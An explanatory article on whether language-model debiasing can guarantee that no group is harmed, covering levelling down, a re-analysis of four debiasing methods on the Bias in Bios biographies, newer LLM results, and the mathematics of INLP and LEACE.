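# Can language models be debiased with a guarantee that no group is harmed?

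## What it means to debias a language model without harming anyone

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Engineers train it on a very large collection of human writing, and it learns the patterns in that writing. Some of these patterns are about people, such as which pronouns appear near which jobs, which names appear near reports of arrests, and which dialects are common or rare in print. Debiasing means trying to undo the unwanted patterns. Researchers change the training data, the training procedure, the numbers inside the model or its output, usually so that the model will serve women and men, or speakers of different dialects, more equally.

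A debiasing method can narrow the difference in how well a language model serves two groups by making the model worse for the group it served well, and sometimes it makes the model worse for both. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, noted that the field lacks a principled method that can guarantee both a smaller difference and no harm to the group that debiasing is meant to help. Whether such a guarantee is possible depends on what it must ensure, for which quantity and for whom.

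### Representations, classifiers and the gap

A language model turns each text into a representation, which is a vector (an ordered list of numbers, often several hundred long) that encodes what the text contains. Engineers often train a second, much smaller program, called a classifier, to assign texts to categories from their vectors. Zhu and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to advertise a post for a surgeon. A language model encodes people's online biographies, a classifier predicts from each vector whether the person is a surgeon, and the people classified as surgeons see the advertisement. The classifier has no access to the biographies, but if the vectors carry information about gender, it can use that information and may then miss female surgeons more often than male ones.

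Chatbots and writing assistants use language models to generate text instead. The model produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the probabilities it assigns to the possible next pieces. It might answer users who write in one dialect correctly less often than users who write in another. Such a difference between groups is harder to measure than a classifier's errors, because many requests have no single right answer.

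Gender, race and dialect are examples of a protected attribute, a characteristic by which people fall into groups. Group performance is how well the model does its task on the people or texts of one group, by some stated measure. For the hospital a natural measure is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real surgeons whom the classifier recognises as surgeons:

TPR(women, surgeon) = Pr(prediction is "surgeon", given a woman who is a surgeon)

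The gap is the difference between two groups' scores on the same measure. If the classifier recognises 90 of every 100 male surgeons and 80 of every 100 female surgeons, the gap is ten percentage points. Women are the worse-off group, meaning the group that scored lower before debiasing.

### Stereotyped associations are not the same as unequal performance

Researchers use the word "bias" for both stereotyped associations in a model or its text and gaps in performance between groups, and they measure the two quite differently. The Word Embedding Association Test, a well-known test for stereotyped associations, compares distances between vectors to see whether women's names lie closer to words about family and men's names closer to words about careers. The survey *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) classes such measures as intrinsic because they describe the model's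 representations and involve no particular task. Extrinsic measures, which include the performance gap, describe what happens when somebody uses the model for a task.

A lower score on an association test does not establish a smaller performance gap, and a method can remove both the associations and the gap while making the model useless to everyone. In an extreme case, a method replaces every representation with a row of zeros, which removes every stereotyped association. A classifier that reads the zeros can only give everyone the same answer. It either calls everybody a surgeon or recognises no surgeons of either gender, so the performance gap disappears too.

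Less extreme changes can instead leave the gap unchanged. *How far can bias go?* (2024) recounts Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg's 2019 criticism that methods which score well on vector-based tests may only move the bias around within the representation. A classifier can still find it there. A gap can also have causes that association tests don't measure, such as a shortage of training examples from one group.

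The most direct evidence comes from *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024). Earlier work had compared association tests with task results without making sure that both measured the same bias, so this study took the word lists for its association tests from the task data. Association scores then correlated moderately to highly with bias in coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, but weakly or not at all with bias in hate speech detection. An association test can therefore predict unequal behaviour on one task and be almost useless for predicting it on another. The experiments used older models that give each word one fixed vector, and the authors caution that the results do not carry over directly to large language models.

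Stereotypes still matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry describes search engines that returned mostly pornography for the query "Black girls". Some scholars call this kind of harm representational, and a developer may have good reason to fix it for its own sake. But reducing representational harm is a separate aim from equal performance and needs separate evidence.

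### The double requirement

The model before debiasing is the baseline. Write L(a, base) for the baseline's average loss on group a, where loss is any measure of error for which lower is better, and L(a, new) for the loss of the debiased model. Non-harm is the condition that

L(a, new) ≤ L(a, base) for every group a.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, state essentially this inequality for models that process images. By itself it is trivial to satisfy, since a developer who changes nothing harms nobody. Debiasing without harm therefore needs a second condition, that the gap falls. For two groups a and b:

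|L(a, new) − L(b, new)| < |L(a, base) − L(b, base)|

Zhu and colleagues define two levels of success. Base satisfaction requires that the gap shrinks substantially and that the worse-off group does no worse than before. Advanced satisfaction also requires that no other group does worse. The invented figures below show a model's accuracy, in percent, for two groups of equal size.

| Outcome | Group A | Group B | Gap | Base satisfaction | Advanced satisfaction |
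|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90 | 80 | 10 | – | – |
| Pareto improvement | 91 | 87 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Transfer | 88 | 84 | 4 | yes | no |
| Levelling down, B unchanged | 84 | 80 | 4 | yes | no |
| Levelling down, both lose | 80 | 76 | 4 | no | no |

A developer's report that the gap fell from ten points to four is consistent with any of the last four rows. In a Pareto improvement, at least one group gains and none loses. In a transfer, B gains at A's expense. In levelling down, the gap shrinks because A loses, and B gains little or nothing.

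Base satisfaction is weaker than it may look, because it allows the row in which A loses six points and B gains nothing. Advanced satisfaction rules that row out. With two groups, it also requires B to rise by more than A does, since A cannot fall and the gap must still shrink.

Debiasing can also avoid harm without narrowing the gap between groups. Tan and colleagues sort debiased models into zones according to whether each of two groups did better or worse than under the baseline, and call the zone where both did better "optimal." RandAugment, a technique that randomly distorts training images, falls in this zone on a dataset of faces. It raised accuracy for the worse-served gender from 66.34 to 67.69 percent, but the gap between the genders widened from 0.87 to 1.44 points because the better-served gender gained more.

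### The argument over levelling down

Most fairness methods for classifiers minimise total error while requiring some harm, such as the share of real cases the classifier misses, to be equal across groups. This requirement limits the difference between groups but not how bad the harm to any group may be. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that such methods therefore permit levelling down by default, and that researchers rarely do the measurement that would justify it. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about cancer screening, where a naive demand for equal detection rates will often leave some group with more missed cancers than it would otherwise have had.

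*Does the End Justify the Means?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) explains how a widely used method, published by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro in 2016, can equalize error rates between groups by making decisions worse for one of them. A classifier usually produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. Suppose that at every useful threshold the scores separate true cases from false ones better for group A than for group B. Then no choice of thresholds gives both groups the same true positive rate and the same false alarm rate. The method instead picks at random between two thresholds for members of A, which adds errors to A's decisions until its error rates match B's, without improving the decision for anyone in B.

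Philosophers debated this problem before computer scientists did. The levelling-down objection, which Weerts and colleagues cite from Derek Parfit, is that equality can be achieved by lowering the better-off to the level of the worse-off while helping no one. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, retell an example in which ten people each need five units of food to survive, but there are only forty units. An equal division gives each person four units, and everyone dies. Those who find the objection decisive tend to adopt maximin, the principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible, or sufficientarianism, the view that everyone should reach an adequate level. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, attacks the principles that some take to lie behind the objection, roughly that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for people,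 and that only their welfare counts. Even on this defence, equality is one value among several, and a developer would still have to weigh it against the harm.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell proposed replacing the requirement of equal harm with a ceiling, so that the harm to every group stays below a level h. This ceiling can still leave a group worse off than before. In the table, a rule that every group must reach 84 percent accuracy would allow the transfer, and also a model that scores 84 for both groups, although A began at 90. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) comes closer to advanced satisfaction, because it combines equality with a separate threshold for each group. Setting each threshold at that group's baseline performance makes levelling down impossible.

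A more practical reply concerns scarcity. If a firm can hold only fifty interviews, an extra interview for one group is one fewer for another, so a rule against any loss to any group would preserve the existing division. Goethals and colleagues prove that if giving a group more places always reduces its harm, the allocation that minimises harm to the worst-affected group makes harm equal across groups. This allocation must use every place, since a spare one could go to the worst-affected group. And if any group suffered less than the maximum harm, moving some of its places to the worst-affected groups would lower that maximum. With a fixed budget, then, levelling up as far as possible is the same as equalising harm, and it requires some loss to an advantaged group.

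The reply is sound, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The proof moves places between groups without changing how well the model tells candidates apart. If the harm that matters is the share of qualified people who miss out, a more accurate model can reduce it in both groups by giving fewer of the fifty interviews to unqualified candidates. Many uses of language models also involve no fixed number of places. Weerts and colleagues distinguish allocation harm, an uneven distribution of resources and opportunities, from quality-of-service harm, an uneven distribution of errors. A chatbot can answer a question correctly for a speaker of one dialect without depriving anyone else of a correct answer, so scarcity is no reason to make it worse for anyone.

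Seth Lazar and Jake Stone take a middle position, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve that accuracy without "unreasonably compromising" predictions for advantaged groups. This standard allows a reasonable loss for advantaged groups, so it is closer to base than to advanced satisfaction.

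### How strong a promise can be

A guarantee is a proved statement about a method's result, and its strength depends on the data that the proof covers. An exact guarantee on the fitting data means that some property holds for every example used to compute the change. Such a guarantee can be purely algebraic, with no uncertainty, but it does not cover people who use the model afterward.

A high-probability guarantee covers new people drawn from the same population as the sample. It means that, with a probability of at least, say, 95 percent, no group's loss on that population exceeds its baseline loss. A developer may get one in advance, from a theorem about the method, or afterwards, by testing a finished model on held-out data (examples kept out of training). Either way, the size of the smallest group matters a great deal. If a model is right about 80 percent of the time, a test on 100 people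 measures its accuracy with a standard error of four percentage points, and a test on 10,000 people with a standard error of 0.4 points. Testing the old and new models on the same people usually makes the comparison more precise, but the new model can still be worse for a small group without the test detecting it.

Most published work shows good average results in experiments, which are evidence but not a guarantee. Zhu and colleagues, for example, report means over five training runs. Such means can hide a bad run, or a loss in one occupation offset by gains in others.

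Tan and colleagues show that debiasing results on one set of data can fail to hold on another. They chose the best version of each debiasing method on validation data, a sample set aside for making such choices, and then checked it on fresh test data. One method, DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a model, improved both groups on all seven datasets in validation but on only two in testing. RandAugment improved both groups on all seven in both. These are image models, so the numbers may not carry over to text, but choosing the best of many candidates on one sample overstates the winner's performance with any kind of data.

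### What counts as harm

Any such promise is relative to a measure, a set of groups and a baseline, and somebody has to choose all three.

The measure can miss obvious harms. A classifier that labels every biography "surgeon" has a perfect true positive rate for surgeons of both genders and no gap, so it achieves advanced satisfaction on that measure, even though it mislabels every nurse and teacher. Weerts and colleagues describe a test for a deadly disease whose treatment has severe side effects. A higher detection rate helps the sick, but it may come with more false alarms, which injure healthy people through needless treatment. Whether an error harms or helps someone can also depend on how the prediction is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that falsely predicting somebody will reoffend is a grave injury if it leads to prison, but may be a benefit if it leads to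 an offer of support services.

Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. According to the MINT Lab's *'On the Site of Predictive Justice' published in Nous*, Lazar and Stone think that worse performance for a systematically disadvantaged group can be grounds for criticising a model, whatever its later effects. These views are compatible, because a proof about error rates can matter morally while falling well short of proving that nobody's life gets worse.

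A guarantee that neither women nor men are harmed does not extend to older women, or to women who write in a particular dialect, because gains in one subgroup can mask losses in another. The guarantee also depends on which groups are labeled in the data. The biographies that Zhu and colleagues used record only two genders, so their results do not apply to anyone else.

The baseline is the easiest of the three to overlook. If the baseline model was trained carelessly, a debiasing method that beats it for every group may only be making up for that. Tan and colleagues guarded against this by training many ordinary models with no fairness method. For each group they noted the best accuracy that any of these models reached, and their baseline was the model that came closest to those best values for both groups together. Many debiasing methods had no reliable advantage over that baseline. The optimizer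 (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) and the starting weights clearly affected both accuracy and the gap, while model depth and batch size mattered less.

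## A test of four debiasing methods on online biographies

Zhu and colleagues identified the missing guarantee by applying four well-known debiasing methods to a program that guesses people's professions from online biographies. They compared the results for women and men within each profession. All four methods reduced the standard summary of the gap between women and men. None raised the overall true positive rate for either gender, and the method that reduced the gap most lowered that rate by about seven points for both.

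### The biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with a name and a job title, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", and kept 28 common professions, ranging from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors. They removed each opening sentence because it states the profession, which a classifier has to predict from the rest of the biography. They took each person's gender from the pronouns in the text.

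De-Arteaga and colleagues' own classifiers tended to do worse for whichever gender was rarer in a profession. Women were 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data. A classifier that used only which words a biography contained recognised 71 percent of the male surgeons and 54.5 percent of the female ones, so women made up 11.6 percent of the surgeons it recognised. The paper proves that the rarer gender's share always falls in this way when that gender has the lower true positive rate. A recruiter who relied on such a classifier would approach a pool of surgeons with a smaller share of women than the profession has.

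Deleting first names and pronouns narrowed the gaps but did not close them. A second classifier still guessed people's gender correctly 65.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

### The methods and the measure

Zhu and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple classifier that scores each profession by adding up weighted features of the text and then picks the highest score. Their figures are averages over five runs with the same settings. The four methods were:

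- Equality of opportunity, a version of Hardt, Price and Srebro's correction that aims to equalise only the true positive rates.
- Decoupled classifiers, which are separate classifiers for women and men.
- Counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of the training texts with the gendered words swapped.
- Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes from each text's vector the directions that reveal gender to a linear classifier.

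Each profession has its own gap in true positive rates. Gaps in opposite directions would cancel out in an ordinary average, so the paper uses the root mean square (RMS):

RMS gap = √[(gap₁² + gap₂² + … + gap₂₈²) / 28]

Squaring gives large gaps extra weight. Among people who work as models, the classifier recognised 81.35 percent of the women and 42.65 percent of the men before debiasing, and this profession accounts for more than a fifth of the sum under the root. The formula also ignores the size of each profession, so the gap for rappers counts as much as the gap for professors.

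### Overall results

All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | RMS gap | Women's TPR | Men's TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 79.89 | 15.65 | 80.58 | 78.70 |
| Equality of opportunity | 72.81 | 11.98 | 73.35 | 71.41 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 79.87 | 15.61 | 80.57 | 78.67 |
| Augmentation | 79.79 | 14.15 | 80.56 | 78.51 |
| INLP | 78.14 | 12.11 | 78.90 | 76.77 |

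Equality of opportunity cut the RMS gap by 3.67 points and accuracy by 7.08. INLP cut the gap almost as much, with a quarter of the loss in accuracy. Augmentation had a smaller effect on the gap and lowered accuracy very little, while decoupled classifiers changed almost nothing.

In the last two columns, which pool all professions, the baseline recognised women's professions 1.88 points more often than men's. That difference grew slightly under every method, to 1.94 points under equality of opportunity and 2.13 under INLP. A developer would therefore conclude that all four methods had failed if they measured the gap by pooled rates, but that all four had worked if they used the RMS gap. Pooled rates partly reflect which professions women and men hold, because some professions are easier to recognise than others. The RMS gap is therefore the better guide to how the classifier treats women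 and men who do the same job.

### Gains and losses in single professions

The paper's appendix gives both genders' rates for all 28 professions. Men were the worse-off group in 15 of them and women in 13.

| Profession and method | Men's TPR | Women's TPR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons, equality of opportunity | 62.36 → 40.18 | 36.12 → 36.93 | 26.24 → 3.25 |
| Nurses, equality of opportunity | 70.42 → 69.90 | 80.54 → 69.91 | 10.12 → 0.15 |
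| Psychologists, equality of opportunity | 62.30 → 73.71 | 65.32 → 48.38 | 3.02 → 25.33 |
| Dietitians, augmentation | 56.25 → 62.11 | 76.20 → 78.71 | 19.95 → 16.61 |
| Rappers, augmentation | 84.07 → 83.90 | 68.48 → 82.61 | 15.59 → 1.29 |

For surgeons, equality of opportunity almost closed the gap, but nearly all of the change came from the classifier finding fewer men. At these rates, among 1,000 surgeons, 146 of them women as in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data, the classifier would find one more woman than before and 189 fewer men. Women's share of the surgeons it found would rise from 9.0 to 13.6 percent. That helps women if the hospital can approach only a fixed number of people and picks them at random from those the classifier finds. If the hospital can advertise to everyone the classifier finds, the correction does almost nothing for women and withholds the advertisement from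 many men.

The result for nurses is a clearer case of levelling down. The rate for men, the worse-off group, fell by half a point, and the rate for women fell by more than ten points to meet it. Under equality of opportunity, both genders lost in 18 of the 28 professions, and no profession had gains for both.

For psychologists, the two rates began three points apart, and the correction reversed which was higher and left them 25 points apart. It widened the gap in 11 professions altogether, which is odd for a method meant to equalise these rates. The paper describes the correction in one short paragraph and does not explain how a method designed for yes-or-no decisions was applied to 28 professions. These results are therefore better evidence about that implementation than about equality of opportunity in general.

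Augmentation met the double requirement for dietitians. Both genders gained, and men, who had started lower, gained more. With the same method, female rappers gained 14 points but male rappers lost 0.17 of a point, so that result meets base satisfaction but not advanced satisfaction.

By a count of the appendix's figures, equality of opportunity reached base satisfaction in 8 professions, decoupled classifiers in 13, augmentation in 14 and INLP in 12. They reached advanced satisfaction in 0, 6, 4 and 6 professions, respectively. No method met either criterion in more than half of the professions, and augmentation reached half only because the rate for women attorneys did not change. Zhu and colleagues also combined augmentation with INLP, which reached base satisfaction in 12 professions and advanced satisfaction in 5.

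### Weaknesses in the evidence

These counts treat every change as real, however small. Zhu and colleagues' definition requires a substantial fall in the gap, but they counted any fall. Decoupled classifiers passed for the modeling profession because the gap fell from 38.70 to 38.68. Augmentation combined with INLP failed for software engineers because the gap widened by 0.07 of a point, even though men and women each gained about eight points.

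Chance alone can produce some passes. Suppose a method only nudges each group's rate up or down at random, with nudges of similar size for both groups and too small to reverse the gap. Each group's rate can rise or fall, and either group's nudge can be the larger, which makes eight equally likely cases. Base satisfaction holds in three of them: two in which the worse-off group rises and the other falls, and one in which both rise and the worse-off group rises more. Advanced satisfaction holds only in the last of these. Across 28 professions, this method would average 10.5 base passes and 3.5 advanced ones. The counts for decoupled classifiers, augmentation and INLP are only a little higher, and chance could easily explain the difference. The size of the changes is better evidence, and by that measure augmentation had some effect and decoupled classifiers had very little.

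Weighting the professions by size does not solve the problem. Decoupled classifiers score best in the paper's weighted comparison, largely because they are the only method that passes for professors, who make up about 30 percent of the data. They pass because the gap for professors shrinks from 0.20 to 0.19.

Some of the groups are also very small. The published rates for male paralegals are consistent with a test group of 62 men, of whom the baseline classified four correctly. One more correct answer in a group that size raises its rate by 1.6 percentage points. The five runs do not measure this uncertainty, because they repeat the training but test on the same people.

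INLP also worked on different text features from the other methods. It used vectors from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, while the other methods and the shared baseline did not. INLP's effect on accuracy depends heavily on this choice. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced INLP in *Null It Out* (2020) and tested it on the same biographies. Accuracy rose from 78.2 to 80.1 percent with simple word features but fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent with BERT vectors. The RMS gap fell by more than a third in both cases. Zhu and colleagues' figure of 1.75 points for the accuracy lost to INLP therefore combines the effect of INLP with the effect of different text features, and the loss from INLP alone could be larger.

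INLP's results also varied far more from run to run. Its average true positive rate for female surgeons was 42.64 percent, an apparent gain of 6.5 points, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 9.4 points. The gap between male and female surgeons varied by only half a point, because the two rates rose and fell together. So INLP reliably narrowed this gap, but five runs are too few to show whether it helped women.

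The baseline was weak for surgeons. It recognised 36 percent of female surgeons, while De-Arteaga and colleagues' simple classifier had recognised 54.5 percent four years earlier without any debiasing. None of the four methods came close to 54.5 percent. The older classifier was not necessarily better overall, because the two set-ups differ and a classifier can find more surgeons just by labelling more physicians as surgeons. But a guarantee to do no worse than this baseline would have given female surgeons little protection.

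The paper's discussion says that INLP "hurts more than one-third of the groups" in order to reduce the overall gap, but the table it cites gives 14 percent. The appendix confirms the lower figure, showing that the gap widened for four of the 28 professions (architects, dentists, physicians and professors). The other three methods each widened 11 gaps, or 39 percent. The researchers also removed common words from the biographies, including "he", "she", "his" and "her". If they did this before every experiment, augmentation had fewer gendered words left to swap, and the test may understate how well it works.

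None of this changes the poor result for equality of opportunity as tested, because a loss of seven points for both genders is too large and too widespread to be noise. The comparison among the other three methods is much less reliable.

### The same question with newer models

Zhu and colleagues' numbers are now dated, because few developers would classify biographies with logistic regression when they can ask a large language model to read them. The underlying problem remains, however. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) measured how often large language models named the right occupation when given biographies with different first names. In one case, accuracy fell as the names became more feminine (a correlation of −0.55), and in another it rose (0.68).

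Few studies of debiasing report each gender's results separately. *MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022), which predates Zhu and colleagues' paper, does. It tested four debiasing methods by applying each to BERT and then training the model further on the biographies. Ordinary BERT was right for 84.69 percent of men and 83.50 percent of women. The three existing methods lowered both figures while slightly narrowing the gap. The most extreme, FairFil, scored 83.52 percent for men and 82.78 percent for women. The researchers' own method raised both figures, to 84.92 and 84.34 percent. It trains the model on pairs of related sentences, along with copies in which the gendered words are swapped. All of these differences are small, and He and colleagues suggest that training on the task can largely override the effects of earlier debiasing.

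The closest recent counterpart is by Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, who asked Llama models, a family of open language models from Meta, to name each person's profession. They tested several prompting methods and two methods of their own, FBA and BBA, which find the units in the model's last layer that contribute most to gender bias and fix them at a constant value. DDP is a prompting method based on a causal account of how social categories come to influence a model's decisions. These are some of the results for Llama-3.2:

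| Method | Men's accuracy | Women's accuracy | TPR gap | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.68 | 74.84 | 4.50 | 25.61 |
| DDP | 53.92 | 56.14 | 1.20 | 29.08 |
| FBA | 76.19 | 78.54 | 2.38 | 14.90 |
| BBA | 70.01 | 79.41 | 1.02 | 10.48 |

DDP cut the overall gap by almost three quarters, but it did so by making the model much worse for everyone, and the typical gap within a profession grew. FBA helped both genders and narrowed the gap on every measure. BBA also helped both genders and cut the reported TPR gap to about one point, but the difference between men's and women's accuracy grew from 6.2 points to 9.4.

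The same method can help on one model and harm on another. On Llama-3.1, DDP raised men's accuracy from 69.16 to 74.30 percent and women's from 76.39 to 80.47, and the overall gap narrowed slightly. On Llama-3.2, it lowered men's accuracy by 15 points and women's by 19, which testing on Llama-3.1 alone would not have revealed. Lin and colleagues' results table doesn't show run-to-run variation or a breakdown by profession, so even FBA's success could hide losses for groups such as female surgeons.

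Other recent work leaves the question open because it reports only an overall score and a gap. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) compares several ways of removing gender information from vectors on all 28 professions. One of them, LEACE, cut the TPR gap from 14.20 to 12.12 points, while accuracy fell from 81.31 to 81.07 percent. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two genders' accuracies, so accuracy must have fallen slightly for at least one gender on this test, but we can't tell which from these figures. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) applies related methods to Llama-3.1 and Mistral, another open model, and also doesn't report each group's score.

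*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (October 2026) uses the same biographies but defines the gap as the difference between the mix of occupations a model predicts for women and the mix it predicts for men. Of the 16 open language models it compares, SmolLM2-1.7B looks fairer than Qwen2.5-0.5B by this measure, with a gap of 13.3 points against 28.3. But SmolLM2-1.7B predicted the right occupation only 28.7 percent of the time, against 47.1 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Women and men in the data hold different mixes of jobs, so a classifier that made no mistakes would still show a gap, and a method that reduced the gap to zero would have to introduce errors.

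Researchers also find patterns other than levelling down. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, cite earlier studies of image and language tasks in which debiasing harmed the better-off group, or every group, without helping the worse-off one. They then tested eight methods on 44 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting income or credit risk, and mostly found transfers, in which disadvantaged groups' true positive rates rose and advantaged groups' rates fell. The kind of task may explain part of the contrast. In a yes-or-no decision, a model can raise a group's true positive rate by predicting yes for more of its members. A classifier that must choose one of 28 professions can't raise its rates as easily, because each additional biography it labels "surgeon" is one it can no longer label "physician".

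## Removing an attribute by linear projection: INLP and LEACE

INLP, one of the four methods that Zhu and colleagues tested, is a form of linear concept erasure. Methods of this kind change the vectors that encode texts so that a linear classifier can no longer predict an attribute such as gender from them. Some of these methods have exact proofs, which most debiasing methods lack. LEACE, the most developed, provably removes all linear information about an attribute while changing the vectors as little as possible. The proof does not cover how well a model performs for any group.

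### A single gender direction

The idea goes back to word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied vectors of 300 numbers learned from Google News articles. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between those for "computer programmer" and "homemaker", which suggested that gender corresponds roughly to a direction in the vector space.

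To find that direction, the researchers took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because words like "man" have several meanings. The researchers therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Call this direction g and give it length 1. For each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they replaced the vector v with

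v − (v · g) g

The product v · g measures how far v extends along g, and subtracting (v · g)g from v removes exactly that part. A second step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally far from both.

This removes the chosen direction completely, but most of the gender information survives. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender leanings and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original leanings with 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 99.9 percent before debiasing. The vector for "nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to those for "receptionist" and "caregiver", because removing one direction out of 300 leaves most distances between words nearly unchanged.

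### INLP, step by step

INLP learns the directions from data and keeps removing them until a linear classifier finds nothing more. It needs a set of vectors and a label for each one, such as the gender of the person in a biography. For two groups the loop runs as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the vectors. The result is a list of weights, w.
2. Find the nullspace of w, which is the set of all vectors x for which w · x = 0. The classifier gives every vector in this set the same score.
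3. Project every vector onto the nullspace by replacing x with x − w (w · x) / (w · w).
4. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors. If it beats a guess that always names the larger group, return to step 2 with the new weights.
5. When no classifier beats that guess, or after a fixed number of rounds, combine all the projections into one matrix and apply it to every new text.

One round of projection is rarely enough because many directions carry some of the same information. In *Null It Out*, a linear classifier predicted a word's gender leaning with 54.4 percent accuracy after ten rounds on word vectors, compared with 80.7 percent after the removal of ten hand-picked directions, such as "she" minus "he".

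Each round also discards a dimension that may hold useful information. The researchers ran 300 rounds on BERT's vectors for the biographies. When an attribute has more than two values, each round removes more dimensions. In a later experiment on parts of speech, which had 18 categories, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common category.

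*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) showed that much of this removal was unnecessary. It projected out a single direction, the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. This blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed each word's neighbours less. The paper did not prove that a single projection would always work.

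### The theorem behind LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) supplied the proof in *LEACE*. X is the vector that encodes a text, and Z is the attribute, for example 1 for women and 0 for men. A linear predictor multiplies each number in X by a weight and adds the results to a constant. Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor of Z has a lower expected loss than the best predictor that always gives the same output. This must hold for every convex loss, which is a loss where the loss of an average prediction is never greater than the average of the losses. The usual losses for training classifiers are convex.

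The theorem states that these conditions are equivalent:

- X linearly guards Z.
- The groups have the same average vector: E[X | Z = 1] = E[X | Z = 0].
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z.
- Every linear predictor, whatever it predicts, has the same average output in each group.

One direction of the proof assumes that all groups have the same average vector. If each person's vector is replaced with their group's average, a linear predictor gives everyone in the group that group's average output. Because the loss is convex, this replacement cannot raise the expected loss. Since the groups' averages are equal, everyone now receives the same output, so for every linear predictor there is a constant one that does at least as well.

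The other direction starts from guardedness. If a constant predictor is already the best, a tiny change to any weight cannot lower the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to each weight must be zero. Under logistic loss, the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier, the best constant predictor gives everyone the probability p = Pr(Z = 1). The slope for the weight on coordinate Xᵢ is then

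E[(p − Z) Xᵢ] = −Cov(Xᵢ, Z) = −p(1 − p) (E[Xᵢ | Z = 1] − E[Xᵢ | Z = 0])

This is zero only if the two groups have the same average for that coordinate.

A single projection can be enough because, by the theorem, any method that makes the groups' average vectors equal achieves linear guardedness. With two groups, projecting out the difference between their averages makes those averages equal.

### The formula and an example

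Many edits equalise the averages, including one that replaces every vector with zeros. LEACE is the one that moves the vectors by the smallest average squared distance, among all edits that consist of a linear map and a fixed shift. With μ for the overall average vector, its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

W is a whitening matrix. It rescales and mixes the coordinates so that the data vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. P then picks out the part of the whitened vector that is correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the result from x removes that part. For two groups, with δ for the difference between their average vectors and Σ for the covariance matrix of X (assumed invertible), the formula simplifies to

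r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

So LEACE moves every vector along δ, and whitening, which enters through Σ⁻¹, determines how far.

Belrose and colleagues give an example with four equally common vectors. In each vector, the second number equals the first plus the attribute, which is coded as +1 or −1.

| Vector | Attribute | Ordinary projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
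| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The average vector is (0, 1) for the first group and (0, −1) for the second, so δ = (0, 2) and μ = (0, 0). The first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. This gives δᵀ Σ⁻¹ = (−2, 2) and δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ = 4. For the vector (1, 2), the fraction in the formula is (−2 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 4 = 0.5. LEACE therefore subtracts 0.5 × (0, 2) = (0, 1) and returns (1, 1).

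Both methods move the two averages to (0, 0). The ordinary projection sets the second number to zero, which moves the vectors by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE sets it to the best estimate based on the first number, which moves them by an average squared distance of 1.

### A small move can still be costly

The distance an edit moves vectors is a poor measure of the harm it does. If the vectors for surgeons and physicians differ only slightly, and only along the direction that LEACE removes, a small edit makes the two professions indistinguishable. The theorem can't rule this out because it doesn't account for the task the vectors are used for. The risk is greatest when the attribute and the task are correlated.

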